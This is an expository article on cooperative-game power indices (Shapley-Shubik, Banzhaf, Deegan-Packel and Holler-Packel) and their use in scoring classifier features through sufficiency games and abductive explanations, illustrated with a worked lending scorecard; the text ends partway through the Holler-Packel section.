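# Power indices as rules for crediting features: Shapley, Banzhaf, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel in machine-learning explanations

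## Simple games, and how a classifier's decision becomes one

A power index is a formula that measures how much influence each voter has over the result of a vote. Scholars have proposed such formulas since the 1940s for committees and legislatures, where a member's share of the votes is often a poor guide to that member's influence. Since about 2010, researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to account for the outputs of trained models, have applied the same formulas to classifiers. A classifier is a program that takes a list of features, such as an applicant's age, income and credit history, and returns a class, such as "approve" or "refuse". When features are treated as voters, a power index gives each feature a share of the credit for a particular decision.

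Dividing that credit is hard when several different sets of features would each have secured the decision. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A lender approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old borrowing for a degree, with a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000, qualifies on all three grounds. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats the change in the decision when one feature is removed as the simplest notion of contribution. By that measure, all four features contribute zero, because the applicant still qualifies on other grounds whichever one is removed.

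Biradar and colleagues suggest that the credit score matters more than age, because the score is enough by itself and age only helps alongside the purpose of the loan. Measuring how much more requires a rule, and the power indices are competing rules for doing so. They apply to simple games, so we must first express the classifier's decision as one.

### Players, coalitions and winning

A cooperative game has a finite set N of *players*. Any subset of N is a *coalition*, including the empty set and the *grand coalition* N. A *value function* v, which many authors call the characteristic function, assigns a number v(S) to each coalition S. For example, if the players are firms, v(S) might be the profit the firms in S could make together.

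In a *simple game*, each coalition has a value of either 0 or 1. A coalition is *winning* if its value is 1 and *losing* if it is 0. Lloyd Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, described these as games in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, state the one further condition, monotonicity: if v(S) = 1 and T contains S, then v(T) = 1. This means that adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Many definitions also require the grand coalition to win and the empty coalition to lose, which only excludes games where every coalition has the same value.

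The standard examples are *weighted voting games*. Each player i has a weight wᵢ, and a coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least a quota q. The usual shorthand is [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied this model to committees and to the United States Congress in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, also from 1954.

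Weights can be a misleading guide to voters' influence. In the game [51; 47, 46, 5, 2], from *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015), any two of the first three voters reach the quota together, and no single voter does. The voter with 5 votes is therefore in the same position as the voter with 47, and the voter with 2 votes never affects the outcome.

A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves. The game just described has three: {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The list of minimal winning coalitions determines the whole game, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of them. Because the game is monotone, we can check whether a winning coalition is minimal by removing each member separately, without trying every smaller subset.

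A player is *critical* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that player. Each pairing of a winning coalition with one of its critical players is a *swing*. In {1, 2, 4}, voters 1 and 2 are critical but voter 4 is not, so the coalition has two swings but is not minimal. Some indices count every swing, while others use only minimal winning coalitions and so exclude this one.

A *null player*, or dummy, is a player who is never critical. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) uses this definition, while *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) defines a null player as one who belongs to no minimal winning coalition. The two definitions are equivalent. Every member of a minimal winning coalition is critical in it. Conversely, if player i is critical in S, then S without i loses, and by monotonicity so does every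 subset of it. S therefore contains a minimal winning coalition, and any such coalition must include i.

### From a decision to a game

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, spell out how to treat a decision as a vote. Start with a classifier κ and one applicant, whose feature values are a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and whose class is κ(a). The players are the n features. A feature is "present" in a coalition when the analyst holds it at the applicant's actual value. An absent feature may take any value in its range. A coalition wins if, with its members held in place, nothing the absent features could do would change the decision. In symbols:

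v(S) = 1 if κ(x) = κ(a) for every input x that has xᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S; otherwise v(S) = 0.

A winning coalition of this kind is a *sufficient set* (a "weak abductive explanation" in the technical literature), and the game is the *sufficiency game* of the decision.

This is a simple game for any classifier. Fixing one more feature leaves fewer inputs to check and adds no new ones, so a coalition that guaranteed the decision still does. The grand coalition wins because the applicant's own input is the only one left. The empty coalition loses unless the classifier gives everybody the same answer. The game is monotone even if the classifier is not, because adding a feature to a coalition fixes its value without raising or lowering it. This holds, for example, for a model that approves middling incomes and refuses both high and low ones.

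Marques-Silva, Mencía and Mencía (2024) point out in *The Sets of Power* that any yes/no test on subsets defines a simple game, provided that adding elements never turns a yes into a no and the test is not constant. The elements can be features, vertices of a graph or formulas of an inconsistent database. The authors concede that some readers will find this obvious, but reply that researchers in different fields have kept rediscovering it.

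An *abductive explanation* (AXp) is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. It is also called a "prime implicant explanation" or "sufficient reason". The AXps of a decision are the minimal winning coalitions of its sufficiency game. The loan applicant above has three AXps: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one AXp, and the irrelevant features are the null players.

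Voting bodies usually set the quota above half of the total weight so that two coalitions with no member in common cannot both win. In the loan game they can, because the credit score and the bank balance each win alone. This could produce contradictory resolutions in an assembly, but it is harmless here because both coalitions secure the same approval.

The words "every input" in the definition include combinations that no real applicant would present, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. A set of features fails the test if even one of these would change the decision. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) cite work that adds constraints on which inputs can occur. Because these constraints leave fewer inputs that could change the decision, some sets that were insufficient become sufficient, which changes the game.

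### A scorecard with five conditions

A classifier most closely resembles a vote when it is a points system. Suppose a lender gives applicants 35 points for meeting condition A, 20 for B, and 15 each for C, D and E. An unmet condition earns nothing, any combination of conditions can be met, and the lender approves applicants with 51 points or more. The applicant whose approval needs explaining meets all five conditions and scores 100.

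Real risk scores look much like this. According to practitioners' remarks in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), part of their appeal is that anyone can work out the score by addition. The scorecard in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) comes from a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It assigns integer points to five of the ten available variables, and a lender would treat a borrower who scores above the cutoff of 10 as high-risk.

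If A and B are held at "met" and the other conditions vary, the worst case is that C, D and E all fail. That still leaves 55 points, which is enough, so the coalition AB is sufficient (sets are written as strings). A alone guarantees only 35 points and B alone only 20, so AB is an AXp. By the same reasoning, any set of conditions is sufficient exactly when its own points reach 51. The sufficiency game is therefore the weighted voting game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15].

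Four more sets are AXps: ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. Each has 65 points and drops to 50 or below if any member leaves. AC, with 50 points, is one point short. Of the 32 possible coalitions, 13 win: the eight that contain AB, the four that contain A and at least two of C, D and E but not B, and BCDE. In ABC, which has 70 points, only A and B are critical. In the grand coalition no feature is critical, since the applicant would keep 65 points even without A. Removing one feature at a time therefore gives zero for every feature, as it did in the loan example.

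A different applicant means a different game, even with the same scorecard. Someone who meets only A and C scores 50, and the lender refuses. To guarantee that refusal, an analyst has to hold B, D and E at "unmet", because releasing any one of them could raise the total to 65 or more. The only AXp is BDE, so A is a null player for this applicant even though it is worth the most points on the card.

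*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives the calculation for any classifier that adds up one term per feature and compares the total with a threshold. A feature's weight in the game is its margin δᵢ, which is the contribution of its actual value to the total minus the contribution of the least favourable value it could have taken. Γ is the amount by which the actual total exceeds the threshold. Releasing a feature can lower the total by up to δᵢ, so the decision cannot change as long as the margins of the released features add up to less than Γ. A set of features is therefore sufficient when its members' margins add up to more than Φ, the sum of all the margins minus Γ. On the scorecard, the applicant's margins are the points.

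The worked example is a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations they like. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4, and the prediction is "young". The margins for stations 1 to 4 are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49, and Φ is 12.26. Liking station 3 already counts against "young", so changing that feature can't weaken the prediction and its margin is zero. The margins of stations 1 and 2 add up to 12.33, just above Φ, and no combination reaches Φ without both of them. Station 4 is therefore a null player despite its positive margin, like the voter with 2 votes out of 100.

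If a model is not linear, its sufficiency game may have no weights that represent it. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have either a steady job and two years' tenure, or a guarantor and collateral. For an applicant who has all four, the AXps are those two pairs. Valentiner and Volić use a game with this structure to show that some simple games have no weights. Each pair wins, so its combined weight must be at least the quota q, and the total must be at least 2q. But job plus guarantor loses, and so does tenure plus collateral, so the same four weights must also total less than 2q, which is a contradiction. The indices need no weights as input because the sufficiency game and its minimal winning coalitions exist whether or not weights do.

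### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

An AXp explains why the applicant got this decision, while a *contrastive explanation*, or CXp, explains why the applicant did not get another one. A CXp is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to change the decision while all other features keep their actual values. Minimal means that no feature can be dropped from the set without losing this property, so the CXps of one decision can differ in size.

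AC is a CXp of the approval on the scorecard. If conditions A and C both fail, the applicant has 50 points and the lender refuses. If only A fails, 65 points remain, and if only C fails, 85 remain, so both must fail to change the decision. The full list of CXps is AB, AC, AD, AE, BCD, BCE and BDE. CDE is not a CXp because an applicant who fails all three conditions still has 55 points from A and B, which is enough for approval.

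| | Sets | Points in the set | Points outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | AB | 55 | 45 |
| | ACD, ACE, ADE | 65 | 35 |
| | BCDE | 65 | 35 |
| Contrastive explanations | AB | 55 | 45 |
| | AC, AD, AE | 50 | 50 |
| | BCD, BCE, BDE | 50 | 50 |

Every CXp in the table shares at least one condition with every AXp. A *hitting set* of a family of sets shares at least one member with each set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the AXps of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. The proof rests on a 1980s result by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter about diagnosing faults in a system.

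Suppose the features in S are fixed and the rest are free to vary. If S misses some CXp entirely, all the features of that CXp are free, and some change to them alters the decision, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change to the free features alters the decision, so the free features contain a CXp, which S misses. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal ones are the AXps. For the other half of the theorem, changes to a set T can alter the decision exactly when the features outside T are not sufficient. This happens when no AXp lies entirely outside T, which means that T hits every AXp.

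The set BCD illustrates the theorem. It hits AB through B, ACD and ACE through C, ADE through D, and BCDE through any of the three. Without B it would miss AB, without C it would miss ACE, and without D it would miss ADE. The theorem also implies that a feature appears in some AXp exactly when it appears in some CXp, so an analyst can use either family to determine which features are relevant.

Game theorists call this pairing duality. In the *dual* of a simple game, a coalition wins when the players outside it lose in the original game. The CXps are the minimal winning coalitions of the dual of the sufficiency game. For the scorecard, the dual is [50; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], because securing approval takes 51 points and blocking it takes 50. The two games differ only on the six coalitions worth exactly 50 points (AC, AD, AE, BCD, BCE and BDE), which can block approval but can't secure it.

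An applicant who changes the features in a CXp can get a different decision but isn't guaranteed one, as Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva stress in their 2026 paper. This distinction doesn't matter on the scorecard, where a met condition can only change to unmet, but it does once features have more than two values. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) tabulates a classifier whose first and third features can be 0, 1 or 2 and whose second can be 0 or 1. The input (2, 1, 2) is in class 1, and its first two features form a CXp. Of the five other ways to set those two features, only (1, 0) leads to class 0.

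### SHAP's game on the same features

SHAP, an attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, also treats features as players, but its value function is the model's average output when the features in the coalition keep their actual values. A coalition that makes approval more likely without guaranteeing it can therefore raise the value in SHAP's game, but it has a value of zero in the sufficiency game. The Shapley value averages what a player adds to coalitions, and an analyst can apply it to either game, so it explains a decision only once the analyst has specified the game. Huang and colleagues note that the choice of value function and the choice of index can each lead to different outcomes.

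## Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf: credit for being critical

Removing one condition from the full scorecard never changes the decision. The two oldest power indices avoid this problem by taking every coalition into account, including those that only just reach the threshold. Both give a player credit for each swing, meaning each winning coalition in which the player is critical, but they differ in how much credit they give for each one.

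The scorecard has 25 swings:

| Winning coalitions | Points | Critical conditions in each | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 55 | A and B | 2 |
| ABC, ABD, ABE | 70 | A and B | 6 |
| ACD, ACE, ADE | 65 | all three members | 9 |
| ABCD, ABCE, ABDE | 85 | A | 3 |
| ACDE | 80 | A | 1 |
| BCDE | 65 | all four members | 4 |
| ABCDE | 100 | none | 0 |

A has 11 swings, B has 5, and C, D and E have 3 each. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, checks such counts by subtracting the number of winning coalitions without the player from the number with the player. Coalitions that win both with and without the player cancel out, which leaves only the swings. A belongs to 12 of the 13 winning coalitions, so it has 12 − 1 = 11 swings.

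### Shapley-Shubik: a share of the orderings

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the value of any cooperative game among its players. Suppose the players join a coalition one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival changes the coalition's value. This amount is player i's *marginal contribution*, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S is the set of players already present. The *Shapley value* of player i is the average of i's marginal contributions over all n! orderings. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

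In a simple game, the value changes once in each ordering, from 0 to 1, when a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one. That player is the *pivot*. The *Shapley-Shubik index*, from Shapley and Shubik's 1954 paper on committees, is the share of orderings in which a player is the pivot. Every ordering has exactly one pivot, so the scores add up to 1.

In the scorecard ordering C, A, E, B, D, the running total goes from 15 to 50 to 65, so E is the pivot. If the ordering starts with B and then A, the total passes 51 when A is added, so A is the pivot. Of the 120 orderings, A is the pivot in 54, B in 24, and C, D and E in 14 each. Dividing by 120 gives Shapley-Shubik scores of 0.45 for A, 0.20 for B, and about 0.1167 each for C, D and E.

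Nobody has to write out the orderings to get these numbers. Player i is the pivot after a set S of s players when S loses and S together with i wins. The members of S can arrive in s! different orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. Dividing by the total number of orderings gives the weight of each coalition:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. With five players the weight is 1/5 when nobody or everybody else has already joined, 1/20 when one or three others have, and 1/30 when two have. A has one swing with one other condition already present, six with two and four with three. Its score is 1/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 0.45. The same formula, with a value function that is not restricted to 0 and 1, is the Shapley value that SHAP uses.

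Shapley and Shubik imagined members declaring support for a motion one after another, presumably starting with the most enthusiastic. The pivot is the least enthusiastic member whose support the motion still needs. Napel explains that the motion's sponsors therefore most need to win over this member with concessions.

### Banzhaf: a share of the coalitions

The *Banzhaf index* drops the orderings and counts coalitions:

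βᵢ(v) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum is again over the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions without i. In a simple game, the sum is the number of swings, called the *raw* Banzhaf score. For each condition on the scorecard, the other four form 16 coalitions. A scores 11/16, B scores 5/16, and C, D and E score 3/16 each. These scores add up to 25/16.

Several people arrived at this index independently. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who was thinking about voting in the new United Nations. In 1946 Penrose defined a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random, and observed that this is half the chance that the voter is decisive. He doubled the definition in 1952, making it identical to the Banzhaf index. His work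 had little influence for decades.

Penrose's observation also applies to features. Suppose we pick a random set of conditions on the scorecard and hold them at "met". In 12 of the 32 possible sets, A is in the set and the set guarantees approval. In another 15, A is outside the set and the set does not guarantee approval. A's presence therefore matches the outcome in 27 of the 32 sets, which is one half plus half of 11/16. For C the figure is 19 out of 32.

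John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reached the same count in 1965. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that each person's vote should be as nearly equal in worth as possible, and Banzhaf wanted to show that weighted voting was a poor way to comply. He measured a legislator's power by the number of voting combinations in which that legislator could change the result. He used this number only to compare legislators, and said he assumed nothing about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no grounds for counting all combinations equally. By 1968 Banzhaf was calling the combinations equally likely and measuring power as a fraction of them.

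The sociologist James Coleman arrived at the idea in 1971 through an objection to the Shapley-Shubik index. That index derives from a theory about dividing winnings, but Coleman pointed out that most votes decide whether a bill passes, and the winners cannot divide the consequences among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover make the same distinction between power as influence over the outcome and power as an expected share of a fixed prize. They place Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman in the first category and the original Shapley-Shubik argument in the second.

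Coleman also split influence into two parts. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions in which the member is critical. The power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined. The scorecard has 13 winning and 19 losing coalitions, so A scores 11/13 on the first measure and 11/19 on the second, while C scores 3/13 and 3/19. For features, this means that 11/13 of the sets that guarantee approval depend on A, and adding A would make 11/19 of the insufficient sets sufficient. The Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of the two measures. Unlike the separate measures, it does not show that fewer sets guarantee approval on this card than leave it open.

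### Equal coalitions or equal sizes

Neither formula mentions voting weights, so both indices handle equal and unequal votes alike. The only difference between them is the weight on each coalition, and rewriting the Shapley weight makes it easier to see:

s!(n − s − 1)! / n! = (1/n) × 1 / C(n − 1, s),

where C(n − 1, s) is the number of coalitions of size s that the other players can form. Each size gets the same total weight, 1/n, and the coalitions of that size share it equally. Banzhaf gives every coalition the same weight, so a size gets more weight in total if there are more coalitions of that size.

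The table shows what happens on the scorecard. "Others present" is the size of S, before the condition in question joins.

| Others present | Coalitions of this size | A critical in | B critical in | C critical in | Total Banzhaf weight | Total Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
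| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

A is critical for a quarter of the coalitions of size one and for all those of sizes two and three. Shapley-Shubik takes the plain average of the five rates: (0 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.45. Banzhaf averages the same rates but gives more weight to the middle three, for a result of 0.6875. No player is critical for the empty set or the set of all four others, yet Shapley-Shubik gives these two sets two-fifths of the weight, compared with one-eighth under Banzhaf.

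This gap widens as features are added. In a model with 21 features, the other 20 can form 1,048,576 coalitions. Only 6,196 of these have four members or fewer, so Banzhaf puts 0.6% of its weight on them, while Shapley puts 5/21, or almost 24%. If a single feature is enough to settle a decision, its swings include the smallest coalitions, and the choice between the two weightings matters a good deal. If it takes about half the features to settle the decision, most swings occur in middle-sized coalitions, where Banzhaf concentrates its weight.

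Each weighting corresponds to a way of drawing a random coalition. The Banzhaf index is the probability that player i is critical when a separate fair coin toss decides whether each other player joins. The Shapley-Shubik index is the same probability when a single number p is first drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each other player then joins independently with probability p. Philip Straffin derived the Shapley-Shubik index this way in 1977.

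To see the two procedures at work, let p be the chance that each other condition on the scorecard is in the coalition. Collecting A's swings by size gives the probability that A is critical:

p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p).

Setting p to one half gives 11/16, the Banzhaf score. Averaging the expression over all values of p from 0 to 1 turns its three terms into 1/20, 6/30 and 4/20, the same terms as in the Shapley-Shubik sum. The corresponding figures for the other conditions are:

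| Chance of being critical | A | B | C, D or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.017 |
| p = 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.188 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| averaged over p (Shapley-Shubik) | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 |

When few other conditions are present, B is nearly as likely to be critical as A, because A and B together reach 51 points with the fewest conditions. When almost all are present, B is only slightly more likely to be critical than C. Banzhaf scores depend only on the case between these two, while Shapley-Shubik scores blend all three.

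The common p also makes the players' membership in the coalition correlated. If one player is in, p is more likely to be high, so the chance that a second player is in rises from one half to two thirds. Felsenthal and Machover criticise this as a model of voting because it treats voters as if they were clones. Under Banzhaf the players are independent, and each is in with probability one half. Napel points out that this remains true if each player has a separate probability, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, because those probabilities average one half.

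### What normalising changes

Banzhaf scores rarely add up to 1, so many users divide each score by the total. On the scorecard, this gives 11/25, 5/25 and 3/25.

| Condition | Raw swings | Banzhaf index | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.6875 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| B | 5 | 0.3125 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C, D, E (each) | 3 | 0.1875 | 0.12 | 0.1167 |
| Total | 25 | 1.5625 | 1 | 1 |

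Napel compares the indices using a game with the same weights, and remarks that Shapley-Shubik gives slightly more than Banzhaf to the largest player and less to the three smallest. The players rank in the same order in every column, as they do under these two indices in any weighted voting game.

Dividing by a common total preserves the order of the features and the ratios between their scores, so A still has 11/5 times the score of B. But A's original score of 11/16 was the probability that A is critical for a random coalition, while its normalised score of 11/25 is only its share of the swings. Normalising also loses the original total of 25/16. If an analyst picks a random set of conditions to hold at "met", this total is the average number of conditions whose joining or leaving would change whether the set guarantees approval.

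The loss matters most when someone compares two decisions. Suppose the lender raises the threshold from 51 points to 100, so that approval requires all five conditions. C now has a single swing, in the full set, and its Banzhaf index falls from 3/16 to 1/16. The other four conditions' indices also fall to 1/16, so C's normalised score rises from 0.12 to 0.20 even though C is less likely to be critical. Its Shapley-Shubik score also rises, from 0.1167 to 0.20, because Shapley-Shubik scores always sum to one.

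The effect can be larger in models with more conditions. If the lender approves anyone who meets at least 51 of 101 equally weighted conditions, each condition has a Banzhaf index of about 0.08, and the indices add up to about 8. If the lender instead requires all 101, each index is 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Each condition's normalised Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik scores are 1/101 in both cases.

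According to Felsenthal and Machover, Banzhaf never proposed the normalised index. His followers introduced it, and often assumed that a higher normalised score under one voting rule than under another meant greater power. Felsenthal and Machover admit making this mistake themselves. Shapley and the economist Pradeep Dubey had warned in 1979 that the normalisation was "not as innocent as it seems". Normalisation does no harm when the only question is how features compare within one decision. For comparisons between applicants, thresholds or models, the undivided index keeps information that normalisation removes.

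### Banzhaf scores for features

The Shapley value was used in machine learning first and became far more common, largely through SHAP. Researchers introduced Banzhaf scores separately, to measure how often a feature could change a classifier's output.

*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) measures a feature's influence using a table of inputs and the classes that an unknown classifier assigned to them. For each input, the method changes the feature to each of its other possible values and counts how often the class changes, considering only altered inputs that are also in the table. If every feature has two values and the table contains every possible input, the count is proportional to the raw Banzhaf score. On the scorecard, A's count would be 22, twice its 11 swings, because the method counts each swing once from the winning side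 and once from the losing side. The paper also gives axioms that only this measure satisfies, up to a constant factor.

For linear classifiers whose features range over the same interval, they prove that the measure ranks features by the size of their weights. But increasing one feature's weight does not always increase its influence. They consider a classifier with a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which returns class 1 when wx is at least q. The feature's influence is proportional to (q/w)(1 − q/w), which is greatest when w is twice q and the two classes are equally common. Increasing w further puts more inputs in class 1, so changing x is less likely to change the class.

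Datta and colleagues tested the idea on Google's advertising system, whose workings they could not inspect. They simulated 1,200 users with different settings for gender, age and language, loaded a BBC news page repeatedly for each, and collected 32,451 advertisements. Because the output was not a simple yes or no, they used a version of the measure that compares how often each advertisement appeared. Across all advertisements, language scored 0.141, gender 0.124 and age 0.120, which they interpreted as no strong influence for any of the three. The largest score for an individual advertisement was 0.167, for language, on a Spanish-language advertisement that Google showed only to users with Spanish as their setting. The average language score was 0.033. This confirms that the measure can find an obvious case of targeting, but they call the results illustrative. They also note that an ordinary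 dataset may contain few or no pairs of inputs that differ in just one feature, which leaves little or nothing to count.

*Banzhaf Random Forests* (2015) uses the Banzhaf index to build a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify an input through a series of splits on single features. At a node, the method draws a small random group of features and uses the index to select among them. The small group also limits the number of coalitions to check.

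Kulynych and Troncoso (2017), in *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, treated the classifier as the game. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the features equal to 1 form the coalition. A trained classifier may not be monotone, so switching a feature on can move some inputs into class 1 and others out of it. For example, if a classifier returns 1 when exactly one of two features is on, switching on either feature always changes the class, but it moves half the inputs into class 1 and half out of it, so the ordinary Banzhaf formula gives zero. Kulynych and Troncoso therefore count changes in both directions equally. The sufficiency game is monotone for any classifier, so it does not need this correction.

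With this version, a feature that scores zero cannot change the class of any possible input. A developer can therefore remove it without changing any classification, as long as the application uses only the class, not the model's confidence. A low but positive score does not guarantee this. Kulynych and Troncoso suggest a second use in security, where an attacker may submit inputs that look nothing like the usual data. Because the index counts all inputs equally, it indicates which features offer the most opportunities to change the class.

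They computed exact scores for a small neural network that classifies heart scans, each described by 22 binary features. The dataset held 267 scans, 187 for training and 80 for testing. The scores were very close to the average size of the network's gradients, which measure how steeply its output changes with each feature. They remark on how odd this is. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, and people invented power indices because weights can misrepresent power. When they counted only the inputs in the dataset, some other features stood out, including one that a sparse logistic regression had discarded. One small network is weak evidence that gradients can stand in for Banzhaf scores, but the second result shows that the choice of inputs to count can change which features stand out within a single model.

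All these scores describe features one at a time. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, wanted to capture joint effects, such as that of "not" and "bad" in a review that calls a film "not a bad movie". They compare an input with a baseline, for example an applicant with average or zero values, and let v(S) be the change in the model's output when the features in S take their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline. For two features i and j, and a set T of other features already switched to their actual values, the joint effect is

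v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The *Banzhaf interaction index* averages this quantity over all sets T with equal weight. The same construction works for larger groups, and for a single feature it reduces to the Banzhaf index.

If the baseline applicant on the scorecard meets no conditions, this game is the same as the sufficiency game of the approved applicant. A and B then have an interaction of 3/8. They are complements because, for half of the eight possible sets T, adding either one alone is not enough but adding both secures approval. B and C have an interaction of −1/8. When A and D are present, for example, either B or C secures approval and adding the other changes nothing, so they are partly substitutes. The individual scores of 5/16 and 3/16 don't show these interactions.

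In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) argued for replacing Shapley values with Banzhaf values in SHAP-style explanations of tree models. They use an estimate of SHAP's value function, so the scores are changes in a prediction and no coalition wins or loses. They cite speed and numerical accuracy, and also argue that Banzhaf values are easier to understand. A Banzhaf value is the expected change in the prediction when a feature joins a random coalition, whereas a Shapley value depends on orderings of the features, and they see no reason why (man, 40) should differ from (40, man).

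Banzhaf had made a similar complaint about Shapley and Shubik in 1965, which Felsenthal and Machover consider a misunderstanding. The orderings are one way to calculate the Shapley value, and the two-step draw with a common p gives the same number without ordering the features. A user of Shapley values does have to accept equal weight for every coalition size. That is harder to explain than a coin toss, so Karczmarz and colleagues have a point about simplicity, but that point does not depend on whether features come in an order.

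Létoffé and colleagues defined both indices for the sufficiency game in 2024, drawing on Shapley and Shubik's description of a member's power as "the chance he has of being critical to the success of a winning coalition". A feature's score depends on how often it is critical to guaranteeing one particular decision. The resulting Banzhaf scores match Kulynych and Troncoso's count over all inputs for the approved applicant on the scorecard, but not for the refused applicant who meets only A and C. That refusal has a single abductive explanation, BDE, so B, D and E each have a Banzhaf index of 1/4 and a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3, and A scores zero on both. The count over all inputs is the same for every applicant, so it still gives A 11/16.

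## Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel: credit for belonging to minimal winning coalitions

The Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices give credit only for belonging to a minimal winning coalition. For a decision, these coalitions are the AXps, so an analyst can calculate both indices from the list of AXps alone. The scorecard has five: AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. Ten of its 25 swings receive no credit because they occur in coalitions that would still win without one of their members, as ABC would without C.

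Counting only minimal winning coalitions removes seven of A's 11 swings and three of B's five. C, D and E keep all of theirs, because they are never critical in a coalition that could lose another member and still win.

### Deegan-Packel: an equal share of the prize

Deegan and Packel (1978), in *A new index of power for simple n-person games*, offered their index as an alternative to Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf. Freixas and Pons (2019), in *A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games*, set out its assumptions: only minimal winning coalitions form, all of them are equally likely, and the members of the one that forms divide the prize equally. A player's power is its expected share of the prize.

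The restriction to minimal winning coalitions follows the "size principle" of the political scientist William Riker, who argued in 1962 that players build coalitions just large enough to win, since any extra member would only take a share of the winnings. Deegan and Packel (1983), in *To the (Minimal Winning) Victors Go the (Equally Divided) Spoils*, assume that the members of such a coalition divide the spoils equally. They had in mind committees and legislatures whose members want to bring about change and care more about power than money.

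If m is the number of minimal winning coalitions and |M| is the number of members in coalition M, the index is

DPᵢ(v) = (1/m) × Σ 1/|M|,

where the sum runs over the minimal winning coalitions that contain player i. On the scorecard, A receives 1/2 from AB and 1/3 from each of ACD, ACE and ADE, for a sum of 1.5. B receives 1/2 from AB and 1/4 from BCDE, or 0.75. C receives 1/3 from ACD, 1/3 from ACE and 1/4 from BCDE, or 11/12, and D and E receive the same. Dividing by the five coalitions gives 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and about 0.183 for each of the others.

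Napel mentions another reading of the formula, in which one member, picked at random, decides for the whole coalition and the members split nothing. For features, this means picking one of the AXps at random and then one of its features at random. The chance of picking A is 0.30.

### Holler-Packel: a prize that nobody has to divide

Manfred Holler, an economist at the University of Hamburg, simply counted the minimal winning coalitions that contain each player:

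hᵢ(v) = the number of minimal winning coalitions that contain i.

The counts on the scorecard are 4 for A, 2 for B, and 3 each for C, D and E. Holler first used the method in a 1978 study of the Finnish parliament, where he compared the parties' counts with their record of taking part in government since 1948. Deegan and Packel published their article the same year, but neither side knew of the other, according to Holler (2019) in *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index*. In 1978 Holler was not yet convinced by his own index, because some parties scored lower than parties with fewer seats, and he thought the normalised Banzhaf index suited the study better.

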